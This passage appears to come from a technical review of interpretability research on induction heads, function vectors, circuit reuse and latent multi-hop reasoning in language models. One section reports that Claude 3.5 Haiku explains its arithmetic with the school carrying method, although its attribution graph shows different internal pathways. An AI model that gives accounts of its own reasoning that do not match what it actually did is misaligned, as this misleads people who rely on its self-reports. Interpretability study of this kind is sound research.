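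The two scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated in all four models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. When the next word was "windowpane" (split into "window", "p" and "ane"), token-copying heads attended to "window" and concept heads attended to "ane", where the model has read the complete word. But each head had a tiny effect. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The evidence for two routes therefore comes mostly from disabling many of these heads together.

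The team tested this with lists of ten words, each followed by a second list of their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. The model had to complete the second list by supplying its last item. To disable a head, the team replaced its output with its average output on ordinary text.

| Task in Llama-2-7b | Token-copying heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
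| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Large drop |

The model can copy English words either token by token or by meaning, so it can still copy them when one of these routes is disabled. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, the model began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat. Llama-3-8b, for example, rewrote a Python loop as a one-line expression that does the same thing.

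The separation is weaker in other cases. Disabling concept heads harmed translation less for single-token words, so token-copying heads may help translate them. In OLMo-2-7b, disabling concept heads also made the model worse at copying random tokens, and some of its concept heads had copied single tokens earlier in training. In Pythia-6.9b, disabling token-copying heads also harmed translation. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other three models were trained on at least 2 trillion, and suggest that the two kinds of head may not have fully separated.

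These results limit what token-by-token induction can explain, at least in the Llama models. They are compatible with the broader hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues, who define induction heads as heads that copy repeated random tokens but propose that some also match and copy similar words. The translation head in their 13-billion-parameter model copied random tokens poorly and may have been closer to a concept head.

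Concept heads also seem to carry a meaning that the model can express in more than one language. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b one prompt that translated a word from Spanish to Italian and another that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. They patched the outputs of the top concept heads from the first prompt into the second. When the Spanish word meant "child", the model wrote the Chinese word for "child", combining the meaning from the first prompt with the output language of the second. Patching worked best with 80 heads, about 8% of the model's total. The models were trained mainly on English, and the team thinks these shared representations are probably biased towards it.

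### Function vectors

Given a prompt such as "hot: cold, big: small, early:", a model has to infer from the examples that the task is to give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a few attention heads carry the result of this inference to the end of the prompt. A function vector is a vector taken from these heads that makes a model perform a particular operation.

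To extract one for antonyms, the team first runs many prompts with correct examples and averages each head's output at the last token. They then shuffle the answers within each prompt, so the examples no longer show a consistent relationship. They patch the average output of one head at a time into the shuffled prompts and measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer. After averaging this effect over many tasks, they select the heads with the largest effects (10 of 448 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters). The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs:

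$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $h$ on correct examples of the task. The same heads serve every task, and only their outputs differ.

The team then took a prompt that contained only a query word and added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures count only words that the model got right when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", adding the antonym vector raised the share of GPT-J's continuations that contained the antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%.

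The vector seems to trigger an operation that other components perform, rather than contain the answers itself. It was much less effective when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, which suggests that the layers between that point and the output are needed to compute the answer. When converted directly into tokens, the antonym vector gave words such as "lesser", "wrong" and "negate". A substitute vector that matched only its top 100 tokens had an accuracy of 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original. Todd and colleagues did not identify the components that perform the operation.

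According to Feucht and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt argued in 2025 that models learn a task from examples mainly through the heads behind function vectors, rather than through token-copying heads. This need not contradict Olsson and colleagues, who measured in-context learning by how much easier text becomes to predict as it goes on. A model could copy tokens to predict a repeated name and use function vectors to work out a task.

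Feucht and colleagues compared the function-vector heads with concept heads by patching both between translation prompts. When they moved the function-vector heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model still translated the German word but wrote the answer in English. Patching the concept heads had changed the word and kept the output language. Translation therefore seems to combine at least two signals, one for the meaning and one for what to do with it. The two groups of heads overlap, since the highest-scoring concept head in each Llama model was also its highest-scoring function-vector head.

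Other researchers have since extended the method. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) describes function vectors built from 16 to 80 heads in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) adapts the extraction to prompts that specify a task without examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) avoids the shuffled prompts by looking for heads whose output on a task differs most from their average output on general text.

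### Adding and subtracting operations

If function vectors stand for operations, arithmetic on them might produce new operations. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and giving the capital of the first item, and then computed

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

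This should work if each vector is the sum of one part for choosing an item and another for transforming it. The parts for "first" and "copy" then cancel, which leaves "last" and "capital". The results for GPT-J were mixed:

| Operation on the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector extracted from examples | Vector made by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
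| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |

For capitals, the combined vector worked better than ten real examples, which is good evidence that the model can represent "which item" and "which operation" separately. The low scores are harder to interpret. GPT-J forms plurals with 90% accuracy when it has examples, but less than 30% with either the combined vector or the one extracted directly, so a single vector may leave out something the examples provide. The arithmetic itself failed most clearly for French, where the combined vector did worse than the extracted one.

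Each of these combinations involves choosing an item and transforming it. Todd and colleagues suggest that the combinations may work because separate mechanisms could find the item and transform it. In this experiment, they did not test whether two transformations can be chained, such as finding the opposite of a word and then translating that opposite into French.

### Function vectors across languages

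A vector taken from English-to-French examples could represent "translate into French" or just "translate". In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish examples in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They tested each vector on 120 English words and their translations into ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

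Adding any of the three vectors raised the correct translation in the model's ranking of next tokens in all ten languages. For "password", one model gave higher probabilities to the Italian "parola", the Spanish "contraseña" and the Russian "пароль" at once. Six to eight of the top ten heads were the same in every translation direction tested. Removing a vector's direction from the residual stream made translation worse in languages other than the one the vector came from, but changed scores on general benchmarks by at most 1–2 percentage points.

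This supports the idea of a general translation signal, but the correct token could rise from 10,000th to 5,000th place and still be very unlikely to appear. All the vectors also came from translations out of English, so the test provides little evidence about other source languages.

The result seems to conflict with the patching experiment by Feucht and colleagues, in which function-vector heads switched the output to one particular language. Both results could be true if the heads carry both a strong signal to translate and information about the target language. Laiyk and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lasnier and colleagues that supports such a split. It found that when a model translates whole sentences, one small set of heads identifies the target language and another preserves the meaning.

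*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests emotion recognition rather than translation. Vectors for this task helped models do it in other languages without examples in those languages. The vectors also improved results when the prompt contained examples, but they could not fully replace the examples.

Vectors that represent a language transfer less well than vectors that represent an operation. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), adding a vector for the task's language gave an average score of 65.9 across 12 languages. Vectors from the most closely related language gave 63.6, and those from the most distant gave 62.1. Random vectors of the same length gave 62.4, which was 1.4 points better than adding nothing, so a small improvement may have little to do with what the vector represents.

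## Whether different tasks share circuits and combine them

Researchers can join two circuits found in a model, for example by disabling every component that belongs to neither. The joined circuit may perform a task that neither performs alone, but this does not show that the model ever joins them when it runs normally. To show that, researchers need to find the same components doing the same job on two tasks in the unaltered model, or show that the model's own circuit for a larger task contains the smaller circuits and connects them.

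### Two tasks that use mostly the same heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an openly available OpenAI model. In the first, indirect object identification, the prompt mentions Matthew and Robert and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", which the model should complete with "Matthew". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, and Merullo and colleagues found the same kinds of attention head in GPT-2 Medium. In the second task, coloured objects, the prompt mentions a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model should give the pencil's colour.

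| Role | Indirect object | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the second "Robert" | Mostly the same heads detect the second "pencil" |
| Direct the heads that copy | Three inhibition heads steer them away from "Robert" | Three content gatherer heads steer them towards the pencil's colour |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Matthew" | Mostly the same heads copy "blue" |
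| Lower a wrong answer | A negative mover head makes "Robert" less likely | The same head is almost inactive |

The inhibition heads and the content gatherer heads both change the mover heads' queries, which changes what the mover heads attend to. The team found these connections with path patching, a version of activation patching that lets a change reach only chosen later components.

The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads between them, and 25 of these are in both, an overlap of 0.78. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.04. Chance can't explain the result, but the shared heads might be ones that almost every task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* raises this objection. It found that circuits made of large components overlap even for unrelated tasks, such as addition and the reasoning questions in the ARC benchmark, while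 circuits made of neurons were specific to their tasks.

Merullo and colleagues point out that not all circuits overlap substantially. A published circuit in GPT-2 Small for choosing a later year than the one in the prompt shares almost no heads or behaviours with the indirect-object circuit. They also found that, on both the indirect-object and coloured-objects tasks, the shared mover heads attend to the possible answers and raise the probability of the one they attend to most. This is good evidence that the unaltered model reuses these heads, though the neurons and features involved may still differ.

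### Activating the missing heads

GPT-2 Medium always answers the coloured-objects question with one of the three colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. The three inhibition heads are active on this task, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to an earlier example in the prompt. They therefore do little to help the model choose between colours.

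Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

The increase is less impressive because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong. The negative mover head lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong colours should raise accuracy even if the rest of the circuit does nothing. This change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%.

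Redirecting only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5% and changed the mover heads as expected from the indirect-object circuit. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and their direct effect on the output roughly tripled. The connection between the inhibition and mover heads therefore works for colours as well as names, although the model does not use it well for colours without this intervention.

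Merullo and colleagues suspect that the problem is the order of the layers. The content gatherer heads, which identify the object the question is about, are in layers 11 to 13, while the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. This information may arrive too late for the inhibition heads to use. The team did not test this, but if they are right, two compatible circuits can fail to combine because the one that should act first is too deep in the model.

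### What a head attends to and what it does

Terms such as "mover head" describe both which tokens an attention head attends to and what it contributes to the answer. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested whether the two occur together in three models that use about one billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B use all their parameters for every token, while OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, sends each token through only 8 of 64 sub-networks.

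Xu first selected heads by their attention pattern, such as heads that look from the end of the prompt to the correct name. Xu then replaced their outputs with average values and measured the change in accuracy. On the indirect-object task, the changes in percentage points were:

| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
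| Heads with the mover pattern | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Heads with the inhibition pattern | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models almost always gave the correct name a higher score than the wrong one, but each depended most on a different kind of head. In Pythia, heads with the mover pattern attended to the correct name, yet disabling them slightly improved accuracy. Xu attributes this to earlier heads having already determined the answer. However, disabling the mover and inhibition groups together reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 37.6%, a larger fall than disabling the inhibition heads alone caused. The mover heads may therefore act as a backup whose effect is noticeable only when other heads fail.

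Attention patterns were even more misleading on a task where the prompt gives two people's home cities and the model must identify where one of them lives. Xu selected five heads in Pythia that attended to the correct city, but disabling them raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of any prompt and only secondarily to the city, and their main output apparently interfered with the task.

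Xu also found some evidence of reuse in an unaltered model, OLMoE. On three of the four tasks, disabling the previous-token heads reduced accuracy more than disabling the heads selected for that task. Accuracy fell by 57.6 points on continuing sequences such as days of the week, by 37.6 points on the question about cities and by 6.0 points on choosing a later year. General damage to the model probably does not fully explain these drops, since the same change improved accuracy on indirect objects. But Xu did not trace which later components read from these heads, so the experiment does not show how the model uses them in each task.

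Xu reports that GPT-2 Small, at baseline, gives the correct name a higher score than the wrong one on only 57% of prompts. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, report that GPT-2 is around 98% accurate on the same task. Some of Xu's results may therefore depend on the prompts or the set-up.

Merullo and colleagues selected heads by their causal effects, so Xu's findings do not undermine their account of GPT-2 Medium. But those findings make it risky to assume that a head in another model has the same role because it has the same attention pattern.

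### Removing half of a task

A model might also solve a two-part task without a separate mechanism for either part. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) calls a model structurally compositional if it contains a subnetwork for each part, and removing one subnetwork harms that part while leaving the other largely intact. A model that has only memorised the combination should lose both parts when a subnetwork is removed.

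One of their models was BERT-Small, a four-layer language model. They trained it to find the odd one out among four sentences, three of which had a singular subject and a singular verb. The fourth broke one of these two rules, as in "the picture by the ministers interest people", where the verb is plural. They then searched for a set of weights that could check one rule while ignoring the other. If $\theta$ is the list of the model's weights and $m$ is a mask with a 1 for each weight in this set and a 0 for the rest, they tested

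$$M(\theta \odot m) \quad \text{and} \quad M\big(\theta \odot (1-m)\big)$$

The subnetwork alone should do better on its own rule than on the other, while the model without the subnetwork should do better on the other rule.

The results mostly fitted this prediction, in BERT-Small and in image networks trained on similar puzzles about shapes. But in one image network that had to check both the number of shapes and whether they touched, only the rule about touching had a clearly separable subnetwork. Three of the image results did not differ significantly from those for an untrained network. BERT-Small's subnetworks were more consistently separable when it had first been trained on general text, which is encouraging for larger language models that also start with such training. Prior training had no such benefit in the image networks.

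The removal test is better evidence than the mask search about how the model normally works, because it shows that the model was relying on the removed weights. A mask search chooses among an enormous number of possible subnetworks, so researchers could assemble a rule-checker that the model never uses. The task only required both rules to hold, and neither rule needed the result of the other, so the experiment is evidence that the model has separable parts but not that it chains them together.

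In 2021, by contrast, Csordás and colleagues concluded that networks do not flexibly recombine their parts, because a subnetwork for one portion of a compositional dataset often failed on other portions. Lepori and colleagues reply that Csordás's team did not look for subnetworks that perform individual operations, such as the "repeat" operation needed to turn "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". The findings are compatible, because a network could have separable parts for one task and still not reuse them in others.

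### Joining circuits for string operations

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, did look for circuits for individual operations. They trained a model with 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit strings of symbols. It was an encoder-decoder, meaning that one half of the model reads the input and the other half writes the output. Six of the operations change a single string:

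| Operation | Output for the string A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

The other four operations join two strings or delete one of them. The input always includes the operation's name. The model got 94–100% of the single-string problems right and 83–100% of the two-string problems.

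The team then learned one mask for each operation. A mask has an entry for each individual output value of the attention and MLP modules, and training finds the mask that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\Big(M,\; M \mid \mathrm{do}\big(z = m \odot z_x + (1-m)\odot \tilde{z}\big)\Big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1, \qquad m = \sigma(\beta s)$$

Here $z_x$ is the model's activity on the input and $\tilde{z}$ is its average activity on that operation. A component works normally where $m$ is 1 and only supplies its average where $m$ is 0. The first term penalises differences from the full model's output, and the second penalises large circuits. Training adjusts the numbers $s$, while $\beta$ rises to push each entry of $m$ towards 0 or 1. To check the method, the team applied it to small models compiled from hand-written programs, and it recovered the known circuits.

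Some circuits could perform more than one operation. The repeat circuit solved 90% of copying problems, and the echo circuit solved 83%. The copy circuit was the smallest of the ten, and most of it lay inside the others, which suggests that the model reuses the same copying components in several operations. But the copy circuit could not repeat a string, even though repeating is copying twice, so the larger circuits must do more than copy.

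Two details make the cross-task scores harder to interpret. First, many operations output the same symbol at some positions. The copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 on swapping across all positions, but 0.01 across only those where copying and swapping give different answers. Second, disabled components still supply their average activity from the circuit's original operation, which may push the output towards that operation. When the team used zero instead of the average, the pattern among the single-string operations disappeared. Mondorf and colleagues think zeroing components disrupts the model too much, but the result shows that a circuit's behaviour also depends on what replaces the parts outside it.

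To combine two circuits, the team kept every component that belonged to either. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

| Circuits joined | Tested on | First alone | Second alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Swap and reverse | Shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| Swap and repeat | Reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| Swap and repeat | Repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |

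The first row is the most striking, but the joined circuit does not chain the two operations. Repeating a string and then reversing it would give D C B A D C B A, which is not echo. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit moves the model's activity towards another operation the full model can already perform. The full model gets 99.9% of echo problems right, so the union may restore enough of its echo circuit. Adding an equally large random set of components to the repeat circuit would help test this explanation.

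The last row is also hard to reconcile with cleanly separable modules, because adding the swap circuit completely destroyed the ability to repeat. A joined circuit that keeps both abilities may still only contain two separate mechanisms, like the circuit Rai and colleagues extracted from a mixture of addition problems and box questions.

The training data limits how far these results generalize to other language models. The model learned from about 83,000 examples of the ten operations and their combinations, in a dataset designed to require composition, which put unusually strong pressure on it to develop reusable operations. Training on ordinary text may put less pressure on a model to keep its operations separate, and such a model has many more of them to store. The team also did not trace how its model applies one operation to the output of a different one, because it found each circuit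 using problems that involved a single operation, applied once or several times.

### Merging 39 circuits from a speech model

*CircuitTree* takes the assembly of circuits by researchers much further. It starts with 39 circuits from HuBERT, a model of speech audio rather than text. Each circuit detects whether a syllable contains a particular English vowel or consonant. The aim is to combine them into a single system that identifies both sounds in a two-sound syllable.

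Taking the union of the circuits worked badly. Some circuits kept 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so the denser circuits dominated, and a weight that one circuit needed could harm another. The merging procedure therefore rescales the circuits and merges them one weight matrix at a time, but only if every circuit stays within 0.02 of its original F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy. It merges circuits in pairs, then in fours and so on. If a later merger fails, pairs that already share a matrix keep sharing it.

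The merged system identified 64.8% of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% when all 39 circuits ran separately. At least some circuits shared 99.5% of the matrices, but all of them shared only 30.3%. These figures measure how much the procedure merged, but they don't show that HuBERT itself uses the same weights to recognise different sounds.

The paper presents syllable transcription as a new capability, since none of the 39 circuits can do it alone. However, the unmerged circuits can do it together, slightly better than the merged ones. Some circuits detect the vowel and the consonant, another decides which comes first, and the researchers' program puts the two sounds in that order. The experiment is good evidence that many circuits can share a network without much interference, but the researchers supplied the procedure that combines the circuits' answers.

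### Comparing joined circuits with the model's own

A more direct test is to find the circuit a model uses for a combined task and compare it with the union of the circuits for its parts. Wang and colleagues did this for problems such as "(61−45)×45". They fine-tuned a model, which means training it further on a particular task, and then counted how many of the highest-scoring connections two circuits shared:

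| Circuits compared | Shared among top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union of the two parts, and the two-step problem | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction, and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction, and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

The union resembles the two-step circuit more than the single-task circuits resemble each other, but neither control compares a single-task circuit with the two-step circuit. If the addition circuit alone shared 65 of the top 100 connections with the two-step circuit, for example, the union would add very little. The controls also show that different arithmetic tasks share about half of the top 100 connections, so many of the 69 shared connections may be used for arithmetic in general.

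More than half of the two-step circuit's top 1,000 connections are missing from the union's top 1,000. Some of these may pass the first operation's result to the second, which neither operation requires on its own. Others may be missing only because the two rankings differ. The first explanation is plausible because Sheng and Fu found components specific to compound proofs in their model.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuits to choose which five layers should receive extra trainable weights during fine-tuning. Accuracy on two-step problems was 67.2% when they chose layers using the two-step circuit, 65.5% when they used the union and 62.3% when they chose at random. The union is therefore a useful guide to where to add trainable weights, but neither experiment tests the much stronger claim that it can solve the problems by itself.

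Before fine-tuning, the model correctly solved 18.3% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300, 39.8% of multiplications and divisions, and only 0.9% of two-step problems. If it could perform each step independently and pass on the result, we might expect it to solve about 7% of the two-step problems (0.183 × 0.398). This estimate is rough because the two-step problems may use harder numbers, but the gap suggests that having both skills was not enough. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on single tasks, the share of connections that changed was two to three times the share of components. Learning to combine two skills may likewise depend mainly on new connections between existing components, but they did not report this comparison for the two-step problems.

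## How a model chains reasoning steps before it answers

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model can write such steps out, but here its next token has to be the answer, so any intermediate step must happen within a single pass through the layers. Researchers call this latent reasoning and call each step a "hop". This prompt tests chaining directly because the second hop needs the result of the first.

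### From Dallas to Austin

A correct answer to a two-step question is weak evidence that a model took both steps. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "United States" only because it associates the country with her. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in training.

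*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses an attribution graph to look for an intermediate step when Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model name a capital city. The Texas and capital-city features together lead to "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to use a chain and a memorised association at once.

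The team then checked the graph by changing features in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model output something other than a capital.

In the most informative test, the team ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A direct shortcut from Dallas to the answer cannot explain this, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and nothing in it pointed to California. The model must have used the state that the team inserted when it found the capital.

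Some other swaps needed stronger activation, mainly when the inserted place was not a US state. The second step may work better on states than on other places that have capitals. The experiment doesn't measure how much the chain and the shortcut each contribute when nothing is swapped.

### Adding 36 and 59

In addition, the steps run partly side by side. The two pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for 36+59 each have several stages:

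| | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reads from the prompt | A number near 57 is being added | A number ending in 9 is being added |
| Combines both numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The model combines the rough path and the last-digit path at the output. 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5, so the rough path can be off by a few units without changing the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compare the middle stage of the last-digit path to a lookup table, because the model has in effect memorised the sums of single digits.

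When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph for that conversation contained the same two pathways as before. A model learns to explain arithmetic from the explanations in its training text, so its explanation need not match the method it learned for doing arithmetic.

This arrangement fits Nikankin and colleagues' phrase "bag of heuristics", but such rules can still be chained. The rule for 6 and 9 depends on earlier features that detect the last digits, and later features depend on its result. The phrase doesn't specify whether these rules are specific to the problems on which the model learned them.

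### The same addition feature in other texts

The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in texts that are not arithmetic problems. One example is a table of astronomical measurements that lists the start and end of each observation period. Earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so the model predicts that it ends at minute 45.

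Another example is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token should be the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. Suppressing the 6-plus-9 feature changed the model's prediction. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is the expected result if the feature supplies the last digit, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

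This is good evidence of reuse, because the feature serves the same function in a sum and a citation. But it explains only the addition. Other mechanisms must recognise the citation, retrieve the founding date and determine that the two numbers should be added, and Lindsey and colleagues leave open how these work.

Reusing addition features also creates a difficulty when a sum is only part of a larger problem. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly continues with 27, even though its features for 4+5 would normally make it output 9. In the attribution graph, these features push towards the output "9" but also activate later features that use 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour the second effect. The addition features can therefore stay the same while the context determines how their result is used. The team calls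 this graph suggestive of a general strategy, and it is weaker evidence than the Sacramento swap.

### Running out of layers

A model can fail to chain two facts even when it has learned both, such as that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Each layer has its own weights, and information passes through the layers in one direction. If the model identifies Texas only in layer 20, but the components that recall its capital are in layer 15, the model can't use the second fact.

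Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this problem in six Llama and Pythia models with between 32 and 80 layers. They wrote 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which requires getting from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. To reduce shortcuts, they discarded a question if the model gave the same answer when part of it was missing, as in "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions each model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite answering each half correctly on its own.

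To find out what a vector represented, the team inserted it into a separate prompt designed to elicit a short description. If the model described John Lennon, the team concluded that the vector encoded him. Lennon (or his equivalent in other questions) appeared at the last token of the song's title in 46–75% of correctly answered questions. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, this happened at layer 8 on average, and the final answer appeared at the end of the prompt around layer 17. Information moved from the title to the end of the prompt mostly in the middle layers.

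In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate name appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed, which fits the idea that the first step can finish too late. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the name appeared slightly earlier when the model failed, so a late first step cannot explain every failure.

In its main test, the team in effect gave the models extra layers by copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, at the same position and on the same prompt, and letting the computation continue from there. This "back-patching" produced the right answer for 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position. The model evidently had the missing fact, and a second pass through some of the layers could retrieve it. But the figures are upper limits, because the team counted a question as solved if any pair of layers worked.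 A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and some may have succeeded by luck.

### A second copy of every fact

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found a more exact version of this limit by controlling everything a model learned. They trained an 8-layer model from scratch on 20 facts about each of 2,000 invented entities. The training data included every fact on its own, plus many two-step combinations drawn from 95% of the facts. The remaining 5% never appeared in a combination.

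After about 14,000 training steps, the model had memorised its training data but correctly answered at most 9.2% of new combinations of facts from the larger group. After roughly 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on these combinations was almost perfect. Researchers call such late generalisation "grokking". But accuracy on combinations of facts from the smaller group stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

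The model's circuit explains both results. The lower layers look up the first fact and retrieve the intermediate entity by layer 5. The upper layers use that entity to look up the second fact, so they need their own copy of the second fact. During training, the upper layers stored only facts that had served as a second step. The model could recall the other facts when asked directly, using its lower layers, but the upper layers did not contain them.

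Storage may also explain why the chain eventually replaced memorisation. Suppose there are $N$ single facts and $\phi N$ combinations in the training data. The number of facts each approach has to store is

$$N_{\text{memorise}} = (1+\phi)\,N, \qquad N_{\text{chain}} \le 2N$$

The main experiment used $\phi = 7.2$, so memorising required storing 8.2 items per single fact, while chaining required at most 2. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that stores less in the long run. At $\phi = 18$, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished memorising the training data. Adding data while keeping $\phi$ the same did not have this effect.

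The same kind of model did generalise fully when it had to compare two entities. A comparison also needs two facts, but neither lookup depends on the result of the other.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to chain two invented facts but could chain an invented fact with a real one. One possible reason is that real facts appear in many contexts in ordinary training text, so models may store copies of them at several layers. The experiment tested only behaviour, so it cannot confirm where the copies are.

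### Learning to look up a number and add it

Training can produce a chain that works on new combinations when the steps suit the order of the layers. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer model on problems such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19", where it must look up b, add 19 and answer 36. The sums are modulo 59, so they start again from 0 after 58.

1. In the first layer, the position of each assigned number attends to the variable before it. The position of "17" now also carries "b". The "=" at the end attends to the two terms of the sum.
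2. In the second layer, the "=" looks for the position that carries a matching variable and copies 17 from there. This is a modified induction head.
3. The MLP layer receives the vectors for 17 and 19 added together, and turns them into the answer.

The MLP layer receives almost the same input whether the prompt says "17+19" or "b+19", so one addition mechanism serves both. In isolation, this mechanism is

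$$W_U\,\mathrm{MLP}_2\big(OV_2(a) + OV_2(b)\big)$$

where $a$ and $b$ stand for the two numbers, $OV_2$ is what the second attention head copies from each, and $W_U$ converts the result into scores for possible answers. It solved 99.94% of all pairs of numbers without the rest of the model.

The team withheld about 30% of number pairs from training, in every form, and never put certain variables in certain positions. The model still answered 99.4% of problems with new pairs and 99.6% of those with variables in new positions. It learned plain addition first, then the lookup, and finally some harder sequences outside the training data. The model generalised only when training included at least a quarter of all number pairs, and about one sum of two variables for every five sums of plain numbers.

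The model's design made this reuse more likely. It had only one MLP layer, so it could not learn a separate addition mechanism in another, whereas a large language model has dozens of MLP layers. The lookup also always came before the addition. Exoo and colleagues did not require the model to do the steps in the harder order, using a sum to look something up.

### Chaining in recent models

Commercial models have become better at latent reasoning, but it remains unreliable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models questions that combined facts they could already recall, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning.

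| Model | Two facts to chain | Three facts to chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

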